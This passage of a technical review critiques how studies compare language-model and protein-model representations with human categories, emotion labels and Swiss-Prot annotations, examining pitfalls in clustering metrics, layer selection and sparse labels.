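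Their 95 per cent criterion has the opposite weakness to the 90 per cent rule, because it measures how much of a category the features cover but not how often they fire elsewhere. A feature that fires on every word would pass for every tag. The researchers therefore checked each tag's group of features on new text. Most groups still fired on at least 95 per cent of their own tag's tokens, but on a typical token, roughly two or three other tags' groups fired as well. Some of the overlap came from features that fired on the first word of a sentence because of its position. When the researchers put a different part of speech in front, these features fired on the new first word instead.

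## Everyday categories from psychology in 40 language models

Psychologists have studied how people sort things into everyday categories, such as "bird" and "furniture", since the 1970s. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2026) used their data to test more than 40 language models. The study corrects its scores for chance, but it gives the clustering method the number of categories to find.

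### The human judgements

The data come from three studies, which Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *human-concepts*, released in digital form:

| Study | Words | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Eleanor Rosch, 1973 | 48 | 8 |
| Eleanor Rosch, 1975 | 552 | 10 |
| Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, 1978 | 449 | 18 |

Each entry has a word, one category and a typicality score, which measures how good an example of the category people think it is. For example, robins are more typical birds than penguins. Rosch found that people largely agree on these rankings. McCloskey and Glucksberg found that people agree less on whether an atypical item belongs to the category.

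The table adds up to 1,049 entries in 36 categories. The paper reports 34 categories, possibly because it merges some that the studies share. It also reports 943 different words, so about a hundred entries seem to repeat a word from another study or category.

Repeated words could distort a score if the researchers pooled the studies. If "robin" appeared under two bird categories that the researchers had kept separate, both copies would have the same activation and land in the same cluster, so no method could match the labels perfectly. Shani and colleagues avoided this by scoring each study separately and averaging the results. But the three scores are not fully independent, and the 48 words from 1973 count as much in the average as the 552 from 1975.

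### Agreement with category boundaries

The researchers took two kinds of vector for each word. The static embedding is the vector a model looks up for a token before processing any context. The contextual embedding is the word's activation at a given layer in a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin." They then ran k-means with K set to the number of human categories and compared the clusters with those categories.

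The mean AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, word vectors from 2013 and 2014, came close to the best layers of recent models.

NMI and ARI showed similar trends, but NMI is hard to interpret on the smallest study. If that study's eight categories have six words each, random groups of six would have an average V-measure of 0.30.

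The paper's appendix casts doubt on the static mean of 0.45. It lists static scores for 33 models on each of the three studies. The highest of these 99 AMI values is 0.29, about four fifths are below 0.10, and BERT-large averages 0.21, so they cannot come from the same measurement as the mean. The table also lists negative NMI values, but ordinary NMI is never negative, so at least one column must be mislabeled.

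A replication supports the lower figures. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, used the same words with K-medoids, a relative of k-means in which each cluster's centre is one of its own items. They also compared words by their SAE features, taking the features that fire on each word and measuring the overlap between two words' sets by intersection over union. These are their AMI scores:

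| Model | Static embedding | Best layer | Best SAE and layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Bolik and colleagues used the larger of the two entropies as the maximum in AMI, which gives lower values than the other versions, but this is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.12 and 0.45. The best layers score closer to the original result, though all eight are below its mean of 0.55. As in the original study, size matters little in the replication, since the largest Gemma model has the lowest best-layer score of the five.

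SAE features did not consistently match the human categories better than the activations they came from. One reason may be that the set of active features is unstable. When the researchers put an adjective before a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically 20 to 60 per cent of the features that had fired on the noun stopped firing. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a measure based on shared features can change even when the category does not.

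### Fixing K to the human count

Setting K to 10 for Rosch's 1975 words gives k-means the number of categories people used. Suppose a model kept the ten categories apart but split each into two halves, such as songbirds and other birds. With about 55 words per category, those 20 clusters would have an ARI of 0.64 and an AMI of 0.86. If the two halves of each category were closest to each other, k-means with K set to 10 could merge them and score 1 on both measures.

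Fixing K can also lower a score. If a model placed kitchen tools closer to furniture than to other tools, forcing its words into ten clusters could join the wrong groups, even if the finer clusters were pure. So AMI at the human K measures how well the model's groups match human categories when the number of groups is given, but it doesn't show that the model would divide the words into ten groups by itself. The paper varies K when it measures compression but uses the human count when it compares the model's clusters with human categories. A study of emotion concepts varies K for the comparison itself.

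### Choosing the best layer

The best-layer score has a selection bias because the layer is chosen using the human labels. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with a true AMI of 0.50, and the measured values vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 32 would average about 0.56. The real inflation is probably smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations. Word2Vec and GloVe have only one set of vectors each, so their scores are not inflated in this way.

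Luck cannot explain a rise as large as the one in Gemma 3 270M, from 0.11 to 0.47, especially since Bolik and colleagues found that AMI tends to increase with depth. It could explain small differences between models. It may also explain why SAEs scored higher than the activations in the three larger Gemma models, because each SAE score is the highest across six SAEs as well as across layers.

A fairer method would choose the layer on one study and report its score on another, after removing the words they share.

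### What old word vectors already capture

Word2Vec learns its vectors by predicting which words occur near each other, and GloVe learns them from counts of how often they do. "Robin" and "sparrow" both occur near "nest" and "wings", so their vectors are similar. Word co-occurrence is enough to produce an AMI close to that of the best layers of much larger models, so a high AMI is weak evidence that a model represents anything about birds beyond which words occur near their names.

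The models may still have the category. Text contains a lot of information about categories, and a model that learned "bird" from co-occurrence has learned to group birds. But a test of richer knowledge would need words whose co-occurrence patterns don't match their human categories, such as the name of a kitchen tool that people mention mostly alongside food.

BERT is an encoder, which reads the words on both sides of a token, while Llama and Gemma are decoders, which read from left to right and predict the next token. From BERT's lead, Shani and colleagues suggest that understanding and generating language may rely on different mechanisms. To rule out differences in training data, they compared the GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5 families, whose data they could match more closely, and encoders still did better. But T5 is the only one of these families with an encoder, so the comparison depends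 heavily on T5.

Tokenisation might also contribute. Word2Vec has one vector for each whole word, whereas a language model may split a rare word into pieces whose static embeddings have little to do with the word's meaning. The researchers found that most of the models' tokenisers share much of their vocabulary and concluded that tokenisation alone could not explain the differences. This overlap makes tokenisation a less likely explanation for gaps between language models, but doesn't rule it out as an explanation for the gap between them and Word2Vec.

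They also judged that words with several meanings were unlikely to matter, because most of the words are concrete nouns. However, the words have a median of two senses in WordNet and a mean of 3.47. In "This is a crane", for example, "crane" could mean the bird or the machine, so the model may represent a mixture of the two or the wrong one.

### Typicality inside a category

A model could separate birds from furniture perfectly and still treat penguins and robins as equally good examples of birds. AMI would not reveal this because it does not measure typicality. A model that misplaces two typical birds also gets the same score as one that misplaces a penguin and an ostrich, although people would find the second error easier to understand.

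To test typicality directly, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each word and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". Cosine similarity is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. They compared these similarities with the human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

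| Vectors | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large, static | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, best layer for AMI | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B, static | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, best layer for AMI | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Most of the language models' correlations were below 0.2, and the layers that best separated the categories usually did worse than the static embeddings. One possible reason is that a layer that places all the birds close together leaves only small differences between them. An earlier version of the paper compared each word with the centre of its cluster instead of the category name, and most of those correlations were also weak.

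The published significance levels suggest that the researchers calculated one correlation across all the words in a study. A correlation of 0.086 counts as significant for the 1975 data, which is plausible for 552 words but not for a single category of 55. Pooling the words could hide a real pattern. If the vector for "furniture" were close to almost every word, even poor examples of furniture would rank above good examples of birds. But Bolik and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each category and still found values scattered around zero, for both activations and SAE features. Pooling is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the weak results.

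These tests use distances between vectors. A model might still name a robin when asked for a typical bird, using information that cosine similarity does not capture.

### Do models compress more than people?

The paper's most striking claim is that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. It scores a grouping by adding its complexity to its distortion:

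L = I(X;C) + β × D

X is the word and C is its cluster. I(X;C) is the number of bits needed to specify a word's cluster, which for a partition is the entropy of the cluster sizes. D is the average squared distance between a word's vector and the centre of its cluster, and β, set to 1 in the main analysis, sets the weight given to distortion. Lower values of L are better. Putting each of the 48 words from 1973 in its own cluster gives a complexity of 5.58 bits and no distortion. Eight clusters of six words have a complexity of 3 bits, and a single cluster has zero complexity but the highest distortion.

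The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every K tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, whereas people keep "inefficient" categories that support flexible reasoning.

But the comparison favours the models' clusters. The human data contain no vectors, so calculating the distortion of a human category requires vectors from a model, and K-means looks for the clusters with the smallest distortion in those same vectors. At the same K, human categories cannot have lower distortion than the optimal clusters, even if the vectors are random numbers.

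Complexity can also favour k-means, because it is highest when all clusters are the same size. A clustering with one group of 41 words and seven single words has a complexity of 1.01 bits, compared with 3 bits for eight equal categories, but it is hardly a better set of concepts. The result is less predictable at larger K, because extra clusters usually add complexity. Even so, a lower L at the human K is not evidence that people compress less efficiently than models.

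A fairer comparison would measure distortion in a space that doesn't come from the model under test. Research on colour names comes closer to this because colours have measurable positions in human perception. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, cite converging evidence that human category systems nearly achieve the best possible trade-off between complexity and accuracy. This conflicts with the idea that human categories are inefficient, although colour categories may differ from categories of birds or furniture.

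Imel and Zaslavsky gave language models an English colour-naming task and found that the models' naming systems varied widely in complexity and in how closely they matched those of English speakers. In an experiment on how category systems evolve, only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of efficient systems found among people, while the other leading models settled on simple ones. Some models may therefore use simpler categories than people do, though simpler categories are not necessarily more efficient.

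Shani and colleagues also found no significant relation between L and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was −0.20 across 13 models, and with so few models the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.39. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), however, reports that a model's closeness to optimal compression predicts its performance. Both results could be correct, because that paper measures what a model retains from its input for predicting the text that follows, rather than how tightly the model groups nouns.

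## Emotion labels at three levels of detail

Fixing the number of clusters in advance doesn't show how finely a model's activations divide things on their own. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) varied the number and used labels that sort the same comments into 28, 7 or 4 emotion categories. They concluded that the clusters mainly follow broad distinctions, a pattern they call "overcompression". Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because nested labels would produce some of the same results even in a model that kept all 28 emotions apart.

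### Reddit comments with nested labels

The labels come from Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, who collected about 58,000 comments from the discussion site Reddit. Three raters read each comment and chose from 27 emotions and "neutral". If they had no label in common, two more raters read it. The 28 labels also fit into broader groups:

| Level | Categories | Category containing "nervousness" |
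|---|---|---|
| 28 labels | 27 emotions and neutral | nervousness |
| 7 families | anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise, neutral | fear |
| 4 sentiments | positive, negative, ambiguous, neutral | negative |

The joy family contains every positive emotion, and the surprise family contains every ambiguous one, such as curiosity. The seven families are therefore more detailed than the four sentiments only for negative emotions.

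Iyer and colleagues used 36,308 comments that had exactly one label. For each comment, they prompted seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, to identify the emotion it expressed. At every layer, they took the activation at the last position of the prompt, ran k-means with k equal to the number of labels, and calculated AMI. They then tried every k from 2 to 35 at the layer where each model best matched the 28 labels.

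The prompt and the position both affect the AMI. In the smallest model, the best AMI was 0.171 with this method and 0.106 without the emotion prompt. Keeping the prompt but averaging over the comment's tokens gave 0.045. The model produces its answer from the last position, so the clusters may partly group comments by the word the model is about to output.

### What the clusters matched

The highest AMI for the 28 labels ranged from 0.171 to 0.213 across models. It always occurred 76 to 94 per cent of the way through the layers, and larger models did not consistently score higher.

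The silhouette score was highest with two clusters (k = 2) in all seven models. To interpret the clusters, the researchers took only the positive and negative comments and matched one cluster to each sentiment, using whichever pairing fitted better. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive comments in the positive cluster and the share of negative comments in the negative cluster, ranged from 0.783 to 0.837. A random split would score about 0.5. The clusters therefore mostly follow valence, the psychological term for how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, but about one in five of these comments falls in the wrong cluster.

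AMI first reached 95 per cent of its peak at 13 to 17 clusters for the 28 labels, 3 to 6 for the seven families and 2 to 4 for the four sentiments.

### Comparing one level with another

For the smallest model without the emotion prompt, the best AMI was 0.106 for the 28 labels, 0.070 for the families and 0.056 for the sentiments. Taken at face value, these values suggest that the clusters match the finest labels best, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes.

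These values aren't comparable because AMI depends on how the number and sizes of the clusters relate to those of the labels. In the twelve-word example, merging "bird" and "fish" into "animal" changes the scores of two clusterings that themselves stay the same:

| Clustering | AMI with birds, fish and tools | AMI with animals and tools |
|---|---|---|
| A: animals and tools | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| B: six pure pairs | 0.59 | 0.37 |

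Coarser labels raise A's score and lower B's, although neither clustering mixes animals with tools.

It is better to compare the levels by how many clusters each needs to approach its own peak AMI. If something about a label scheme lowers all its AMI values by the same factor, their ratios to the peak stay the same.

But AMI would also peak at fewer clusters for coarser labels in a model that represented every fine distinction. If a model separated all 28 emotions perfectly, and reducing k merged related emotions first, AMI would peak at 28 clusters for the fine labels and at 4 for the sentiments. The drop from 13–17 clusters to 2–4 is therefore not by itself evidence of overcompression.

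The 13 to 17 clusters for the fine labels are more informative, since they are well below 28, but a clustering can reach 95 per cent of the peak without separating the rare labels. "Neutral" covers 12,823 comments, while grief covers 39, pride 51, nervousness 85 and relief 88. If the other 23 labels shared the remaining comments equally, a clustering that merged some of the smaller labels and made no other errors would reach an AMI of 0.95 with only 19 clusters. The real labels are less equal in size, so 0.95 would probably take fewer clusters.

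The low AMI is evidence that the fine labels do not form clean clusters, but it doesn't show that there are clean coarse clusters instead.

### Why two clusters score highest

The silhouette can also be higher for two clusters when there are more. Suppose comments expressing the same emotion are 0.5 apart on average, fear and nervousness are 2 apart, as are joy and love, and every negative comment is 10 from every positive one. With four clusters, each comment's silhouette is (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75. With two, the mean distance within a comment's cluster is 1.25, and its silhouette is (10 − 1.25)/10 = 0.875. Two clusters therefore score higher, even though the four emotions are clearly separate.

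*A Proposed Method for Assessing Cluster Heterogeneity* (2020) reports the same tendency in simulations with clusters nested inside larger ones. According to *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025), the silhouette also favours a few large clusters when the true clusters are weakly separated or differ greatly in size. Both conditions probably apply to the Reddit comments. The silhouette can't be calculated for fewer than two clusters, so these results can't show whether the comments form two groups or one continuous spread.

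The two clusters follow valence partly because k-means responds mainly to the largest sources of variation. *K-Means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* proves that, if items can belong partly to several clusters, the best solution comes from the principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance in order of size. With two clusters, the solution depends only on the first component.

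For emotions, that first component is close to valence. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each GoEmotions label and subtracted the average for neutral comments. The first principal component of the resulting vectors correlated at up to 0.89 with the model's own valence ratings. Arousal, which runs from calm to excited, correlated at most 0.54 with any single component, but 0.87 with a combination of several.

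Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, and the researchers averaged its activations for each emotion. The first component accounted for 26 per cent of the variance between emotions and correlated with people's ratings of valence (r = 0.81). The second accounted for 15 per cent and correlated with arousal (r = 0.66).

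Valence is the strongest single direction, but it explains only about a quarter of the variance. K-means with ten clusters divided the same vectors into recognisable groups, such as sadness with grief and anger with hostility, so a two-way split by valence does not rule out much finer structure.

### Emotions that share clusters

Iyer and colleagues also examined which labels end up together. With 28 clusters, they calculated how often two comments share a cluster:

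| Labels of the two comments | Chance of sharing a cluster |
|---|---|
| Same label | 14.0–17.6% |
| Different labels, same family | 5.0–6.0% |
| Different families | 2.7–3.1% |

Different labels from the same family share clusters 1.7 to 2.2 times as often as labels from different families. None of 10,000 random reassignments of labels to families, with family sizes kept fixed, produced as large a difference in any model.

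In the table, comments with the same label share a cluster more than twice as often as comments with different labels from the same family, so the clusters preserve some distinctions within families.

Fear and nervousness always ranked in the top three of the 378 label pairs for how often they shared a cluster, and grief and sadness always ranked in the top eleven. Anger and disgust also shared clusters unusually often, although the scheme puts them in different families. The family pattern held less consistently under hierarchical clustering, where same-family labels were ahead in 35 to 93 per cent of the settings tested, depending on the model. That test also used a different distance measure, so it is unclear which change weakened the result.

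**Annotator confusion.** People have trouble with some of the same distinctions. Demszky and colleagues measured agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa, which was 0.749 for gratitude, 0.144 for nervousness and 0.095 for grief. When they clustered the raters' judgements, emotions that differ mainly in intensity were placed close together, and the larger groups closely matched the sentiment categories. The coarse structure of the models' clusters therefore resembles that of human judgements. Some of this structure may come from the rating process, because raters chose from a table that grouped the emotions by sentiment.

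The training labels should be more reliable than the kappas suggest, because Demszky and colleagues first removed labels that only one rater had chosen. Iyer and colleagues used only the final labels, so they could not compare the models' confusions with the raters'. They therefore describe a mismatch with the dataset's scheme, not with human psychology. The individual ratings are public, so someone could test whether models merge the emotions that raters confuse.

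**Unequal class sizes.** *K-means clustering versus validation measures* (Xiong, Wu and Chen, 2006) showed that k-means tends to produce clusters of fairly similar size. The coefficient of variation of the cluster sizes, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean, was usually between about 0.3 and 1. For the 28 emotion labels, the neutral comments alone push it above 1.6. If the clusters were equal in size, each would contain about 1,300 comments. The neutral comments would fill about ten clusters, and the 39 grief comments would make up at most 3 per cent of one.

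This is likely to lower the AMI even if a model represents grief well. *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* (2024) reports that k-means had low AMI on both highly imbalanced datasets tested, even with the correct number of clusters. Iyer and colleagues did not repeat their main analysis with balanced classes or without neutral comments, so the size of the effect is unknown. Class sizes may explain why grief has no cluster of its own, but they can't easily explain the family pattern, such as why grief so often joins sadness.

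### Testing "overcompression" with probes

In ordinary use, "compression" suggests that a model has discarded detail. To find out whether the detail was still there, Iyer and colleagues trained linear probes on the same activations. They scored them with macro F1, which averages the F1 of all labels so that grief counts as much as neutral. Demszky and colleagues had already trained a BERT model fully on the same three tasks:

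| Level | Random guessing | Linear probes | Trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 labels | 0.04 | 0.360–0.404 | 0.46 |
| 7 families | 0.14 | 0.514–0.556 | 0.64 |
| 4 sentiments | 0.25 | 0.623–0.654 | 0.69 |

(Random guessing here means choosing labels in proportion to their frequency, which gives a macro F1 of about one divided by the number of labels.)

The probes do far better than chance on the fine labels, so the activations still contain much of the detail. Their scores fall as the labels become finer, but so do the trained BERT's, which suggests that the fine labels are harder for any classifier. The comparison is rough because each of BERT's test comments could have several labels.

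The probes also beat the models' own answers. When asked to choose one of the 28 listed labels, the six larger models had a macro F1 of only 0.225 to 0.289. Asking for one of the four sentiments instead raised this to between 0.351 and 0.433. Converting the 28-label answers to sentiments afterwards gave higher scores still in five of the six models, so the improvement came largely from the easier scoring rather than a coarser representation.

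The researchers also tested how many dimensions the emotions occupy. They averaged the activations for each of the 28 labels and calculated the effective rank, which measures how evenly the differences between the averages spread over separate directions. It is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 27 if it spreads equally over 27 directions, the most that 28 averages can span. The result was roughly 8 to 12. If the labels within each family had identical averages, there would be only seven distinct points, which span at most six dimensions. This suggests that the labels differ within families as well as between them.

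Some of those dimensions may be noise, though. The average for grief comes from 39 comments and counts as much as the average for neutral, which comes from 12,823. Random variation in the small groups adds directions that have nothing to do with emotion. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels would show how much of the effective rank comes from this noise.

The probes also choose among all the labels at once, so their scores don't show whether they can separate a particular pair. A probe could score 0.4 by recognising gratitude and love while never telling fear from nervousness. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) partly filled this gap by training a separate classifier for each pair of GoEmotions labels. In Gemma 2 9B, whose instruction-tuned version Iyer and colleagues tested, the classifiers were right more than 90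 per cent of the time on average. But they used only comments that the model had classified correctly, about 19 per cent of the total, which excluded the cases it confuses. The average also includes easy pairs as well as close ones. The result shows that emotions can be easy to separate when the model recognises them, but not that fear and nervousness are separable in ordinary comments.

"Overcompression" is therefore misleading if it means that the models have lost the fine distinctions. The results fit the narrower claim that valence accounts for more of the variation than those distinctions do.

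### Emotion hierarchies in models' answers

A model's answers can also match a psychological scheme better than its clusters do. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models 5,000 sentences, each followed by "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probability of each of 135 emotion words coming next. They placed one emotion under a broader one, such as optimism under joy, if the broader emotion was likely whenever the narrower one was, but the reverse held less strongly.

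Researchers compared the resulting trees with an emotion wheel that psychologists published in 1987, which arranges the same words in broad groups. The correlation between the groupings was 0.38 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 for 70 billion and 0.51 for 405 billion. The method also produced coherent trees from GoEmotions comments.

In a separate test, the largest model named the exact emotion in 15.2 per cent of scenarios but chose the right one of six broad groups in 87.1 per cent. Part of that gap arises because choosing among six groups is easier. Always choosing the largest group would be right 27 per cent of the time, whereas always giving the same one of the 135 emotion words would be right less than 1 per cent.

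When Okawa and colleagues clustered the models' internal representations instead, the groups differed from the psychological ones. This result can be consistent with the family pattern that Iyer and colleagues found, because the two tests use different standards. Related emotions can share clusters about twice as often as unrelated ones even when most clusters mix several families.

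## Protein features and an expert database

Raters read every comment in GoEmotions, so a comment without the label "grief" is one they chose not to call grief. In protein databases, a missing label often means that nobody has checked, because experts have studied only a small fraction of proteins in detail. Precision and F1 still count every unlabeled item as a negative, so a feature can score lower for correctly detecting a property that nobody has labeled yet.

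### What the model reads and what curators label

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Each of the 20 common amino acids has a letter, so the start of insulin can be written as MALWMRLLPLLA. A protein language model treats each letter as a token. The developers of ESM-2, the model in most of the studies below, trained it much as BERT was trained, by hiding about 15 per cent of the amino acids and having it predict them from the rest of the chain. They gave it no information about structure or function.

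Swiss-Prot is the part of the protein database UniProt that experts curate by hand, using experiments and published research. Many of its labels apply to particular residues, the amino acids that make up a protein's chain. Some cover a single residue, such as an active site, which takes part directly in a chemical reaction. Others cover a domain, a distinct unit of structure or function that can be hundreds of residues long. Char, Corley and colleagues report in *ProtNote* that less than 1 per cent of known protein sequences have human-verified functions.

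### Matching features to 433 concepts

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. Each SAE had 10,240 features, 32 times the 320 numbers in an activation. (The figures here come from the preprint. *Nature Methods* published a later version in October 2025.)

They sampled 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and kept the 433 concepts that occurred often enough to test, such as "signal peptide" or "protein kinase domain". For each feature-concept pair, they tried five activation cut-offs and kept the one with the highest F1. A pair counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 on both the validation half and the test half of the proteins. They ran the same test on neurons, the individual entries of the activation, and on SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights.

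| | Neurons | SAE features | SAE features, shuffled ESM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most matches in a layer | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

The first row exaggerates the advantage of SAEs, because a layer has only 320 neurons. The 46 matches are 14 per cent of the neurons, and the 2,548 matches are 25 per cent of the SAE features. The rise from 15 concepts to 143 is better evidence, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to match each concept.

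The 2,548 may also be pairings of features with concepts rather than separate features, in which case a feature that matched two overlapping concepts would count twice. Simon and Zou describe counting pairings in their methods, and they report elsewhere that Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20 per cent of features, which does not fit with 25 per cent.

When ESM-2's weights were shuffled, none of the SAE's features matched a biological concept, but hundreds matched a single type of amino acid. A model with shuffled weights still gives each amino acid its own vector, and an SAE can recover those vectors without the model having learned anything. Matches with domains and binding sites are therefore much better evidence of learned biology than matches with individual amino acids.

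Simon and Zou used the Swiss-Prot labels to choose which SAEs to analyse, training 20 for each layer and keeping the one whose best features matched the labels most closely. They tried only six settings per layer for the shuffled model, but this smaller search could hardly explain a gap between zero and thousands. They also split the proteins into validation and test halves at random, so close relatives could end up in both, and the test half is not fully independent.

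### Counting recall by domain

Ordinary recall would have missed many of these matches. Feature 7653 fires on two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which occur in enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test proteins contained 45 such domains, and the feature never fired outside them, so its precision was 1. But its recall was only 0.011, because it missed all the other residues in each domain. That recall implies an average length of about 180 residues:

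recall = 2/180 = 0.011
F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.011/(1 + 0.011) = 0.02

A feature that identifies every tyrosine recombinase domain without error would therefore count as a failure. Simon and Zou still counted precision by residue but changed the definition of recall:

recall = domains with at least one correct residue/all domains

Feature 7653 finds all 45 domains, so its recall and its F1 both rise to 1.

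This repair makes sense for testing whether a feature recognises a type of domain. But the score no longer depends on how much of the domain the feature covers, so a feature that fires on two residues scores the same as one that fires on all 180. If an SAE split the domain among 90 features, each marking a different pair of residues, all 90 would score 1 and count as 90 matches for a single concept.

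The score also doesn't depend on where a feature activates within the domain. A feature could activate at the beginning of the domain in one protein and at the end in another, and still have perfect recall.

Long labels also become easier to hit by chance. A feature that fires at random on 1 per cent of residues has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a given active site, but an 84 per cent chance of hitting a domain of 180 residues at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰). It would still fail for a rare type of domain, because nearly all of its activity would fall elsewhere, leaving its precision close to zero. After the repair, low precision is almost the only thing that excludes bad matches.

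A feature with a recall of 1 needs a precision of only one third to reach the F1 threshold of 0.5. Simon and Zou describe three features that matched the barrel-shaped part of a family of bacterial transport proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to that family, and the other two respond to barrel structures more generally. If the third feature has perfect recall, its precision is 0.44, so more than half of the residues it fires on lie outside the concept it is named after.

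Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same scoring on the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. Their SAEs matched about 76 per cent of the 256 domain concepts but only 14 to 16 per cent of the 37 short motifs. Part of this difference may be because recall is easier for long labels, but domains may also be easier for the model to recognise.

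### When correct answers count as errors

Recall by domain accounts for labels that are broader than the features, but not for missing labels. Suppose a feature fires on 100 residues, all of them in helices, and curators have labeled only 40 of those residues. Its measured precision is 0.40, although its true precision is 1.0.

In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They trained linear probes to find helices and strands, two common local shapes of the protein chain. They compared the results with Swiss-Prot's labels and with labels from DSSP, a program that assigns a shape to every residue based on the protein's three-dimensional structure.

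| | F1 with DSSP labels | F1 with Swiss-Prot labels | Swiss-Prot "false positives" that DSSP confirms | Unlabeled residues that have this shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.85 | 0.41 | 90% | 36% |
| Strand | 0.83 | 0.33 | 61% | 10% |

The last column shows how often an error picked at random would be correct. The probes' apparent errors were correct far more often than that, so most of them reflect gaps in Swiss-Prot. The two F1 columns come from different sets of proteins, 393 for DSSP and 99 for Swiss-Prot. The check on false positives used only the 99 Swiss-Prot proteins.

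Jedryszek and colleagues conclude that scores against sparse annotations are lower bounds. That is reasonable for errors caused by missing labels, but other faults can raise a score at the same time. For example, they note that picking the best of many features can inflate the score for a rare concept.

The size of the gap probably varies between concepts. Swiss-Prot labels helices only where experiments have established them, whereas the program DSSP can find them in any structure. Many functional labels have no equivalent of DSSP, so there is no easy way to estimate how many are missing. Curation is also slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that, as of 2025, curators of a leading database of short motifs had catalogued only about 350.

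### What the unlabeled features might be

More than 80 per cent of InterPLM's features have no Swiss-Prot label. Some may be noise, some may correspond to known biology that Swiss-Prot has not recorded, and some may be concepts that biologists have not described.

Simon and Zou looked for unrecorded biology in proteins that strongly activated a well-matched feature but lacked the expected label. Feature 939 marks one residue in the Nudix box, a motif that binds metal ions. Every protein that activated it strongly had the Nudix label except one, and InterPro, a database that combines several annotation sources, lists a Nudix motif in that protein. Another feature activated on a protein-cutting domain that was missing from Swiss-Prot but recorded in InterPro. Activations of a third feature suggested binding sites in enzymes that attach sugars, but no database confirmed these, and Simon and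 Zou say the sites need further validation.

These examples show that some false positives are correct, but not how many. InterPro also confirms only that the motif or domain occurs somewhere in the protein, not that the feature marked the right location. A public review on PREreview asks whether a standard search for similar sequences would have found the same annotations. If so, the features are still evidence of what ESM-2 represents, but they add little to existing tools for annotating proteins.

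To find out whether unlabeled features are noise, Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features from examples. Claude then used each description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other proteins. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the true values. The accuracy of a description was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot (r = 0.11). If most unlabeled features were noise, they should have been much harder to describe than the labeled ones.

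But Claude predicted only a feature's highest activation in each protein, not where it occurred, and it could read the protein's name, family and known functions. The test also left out features that fired strongly on very few proteins. The descriptions may therefore capture known protein families rather than anything new.

An unlabeled feature is weak evidence of a discovery. Lindsey, in *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, used a protein language model to look for new proteins in viruses that infect bacteria, where about half of the genes have no known function. Most of the candidates were familiar proteins that the usual annotation methods had missed. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, therefore compare features with more than 20 annotation sources instead of one.

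### Using geometry instead of labels

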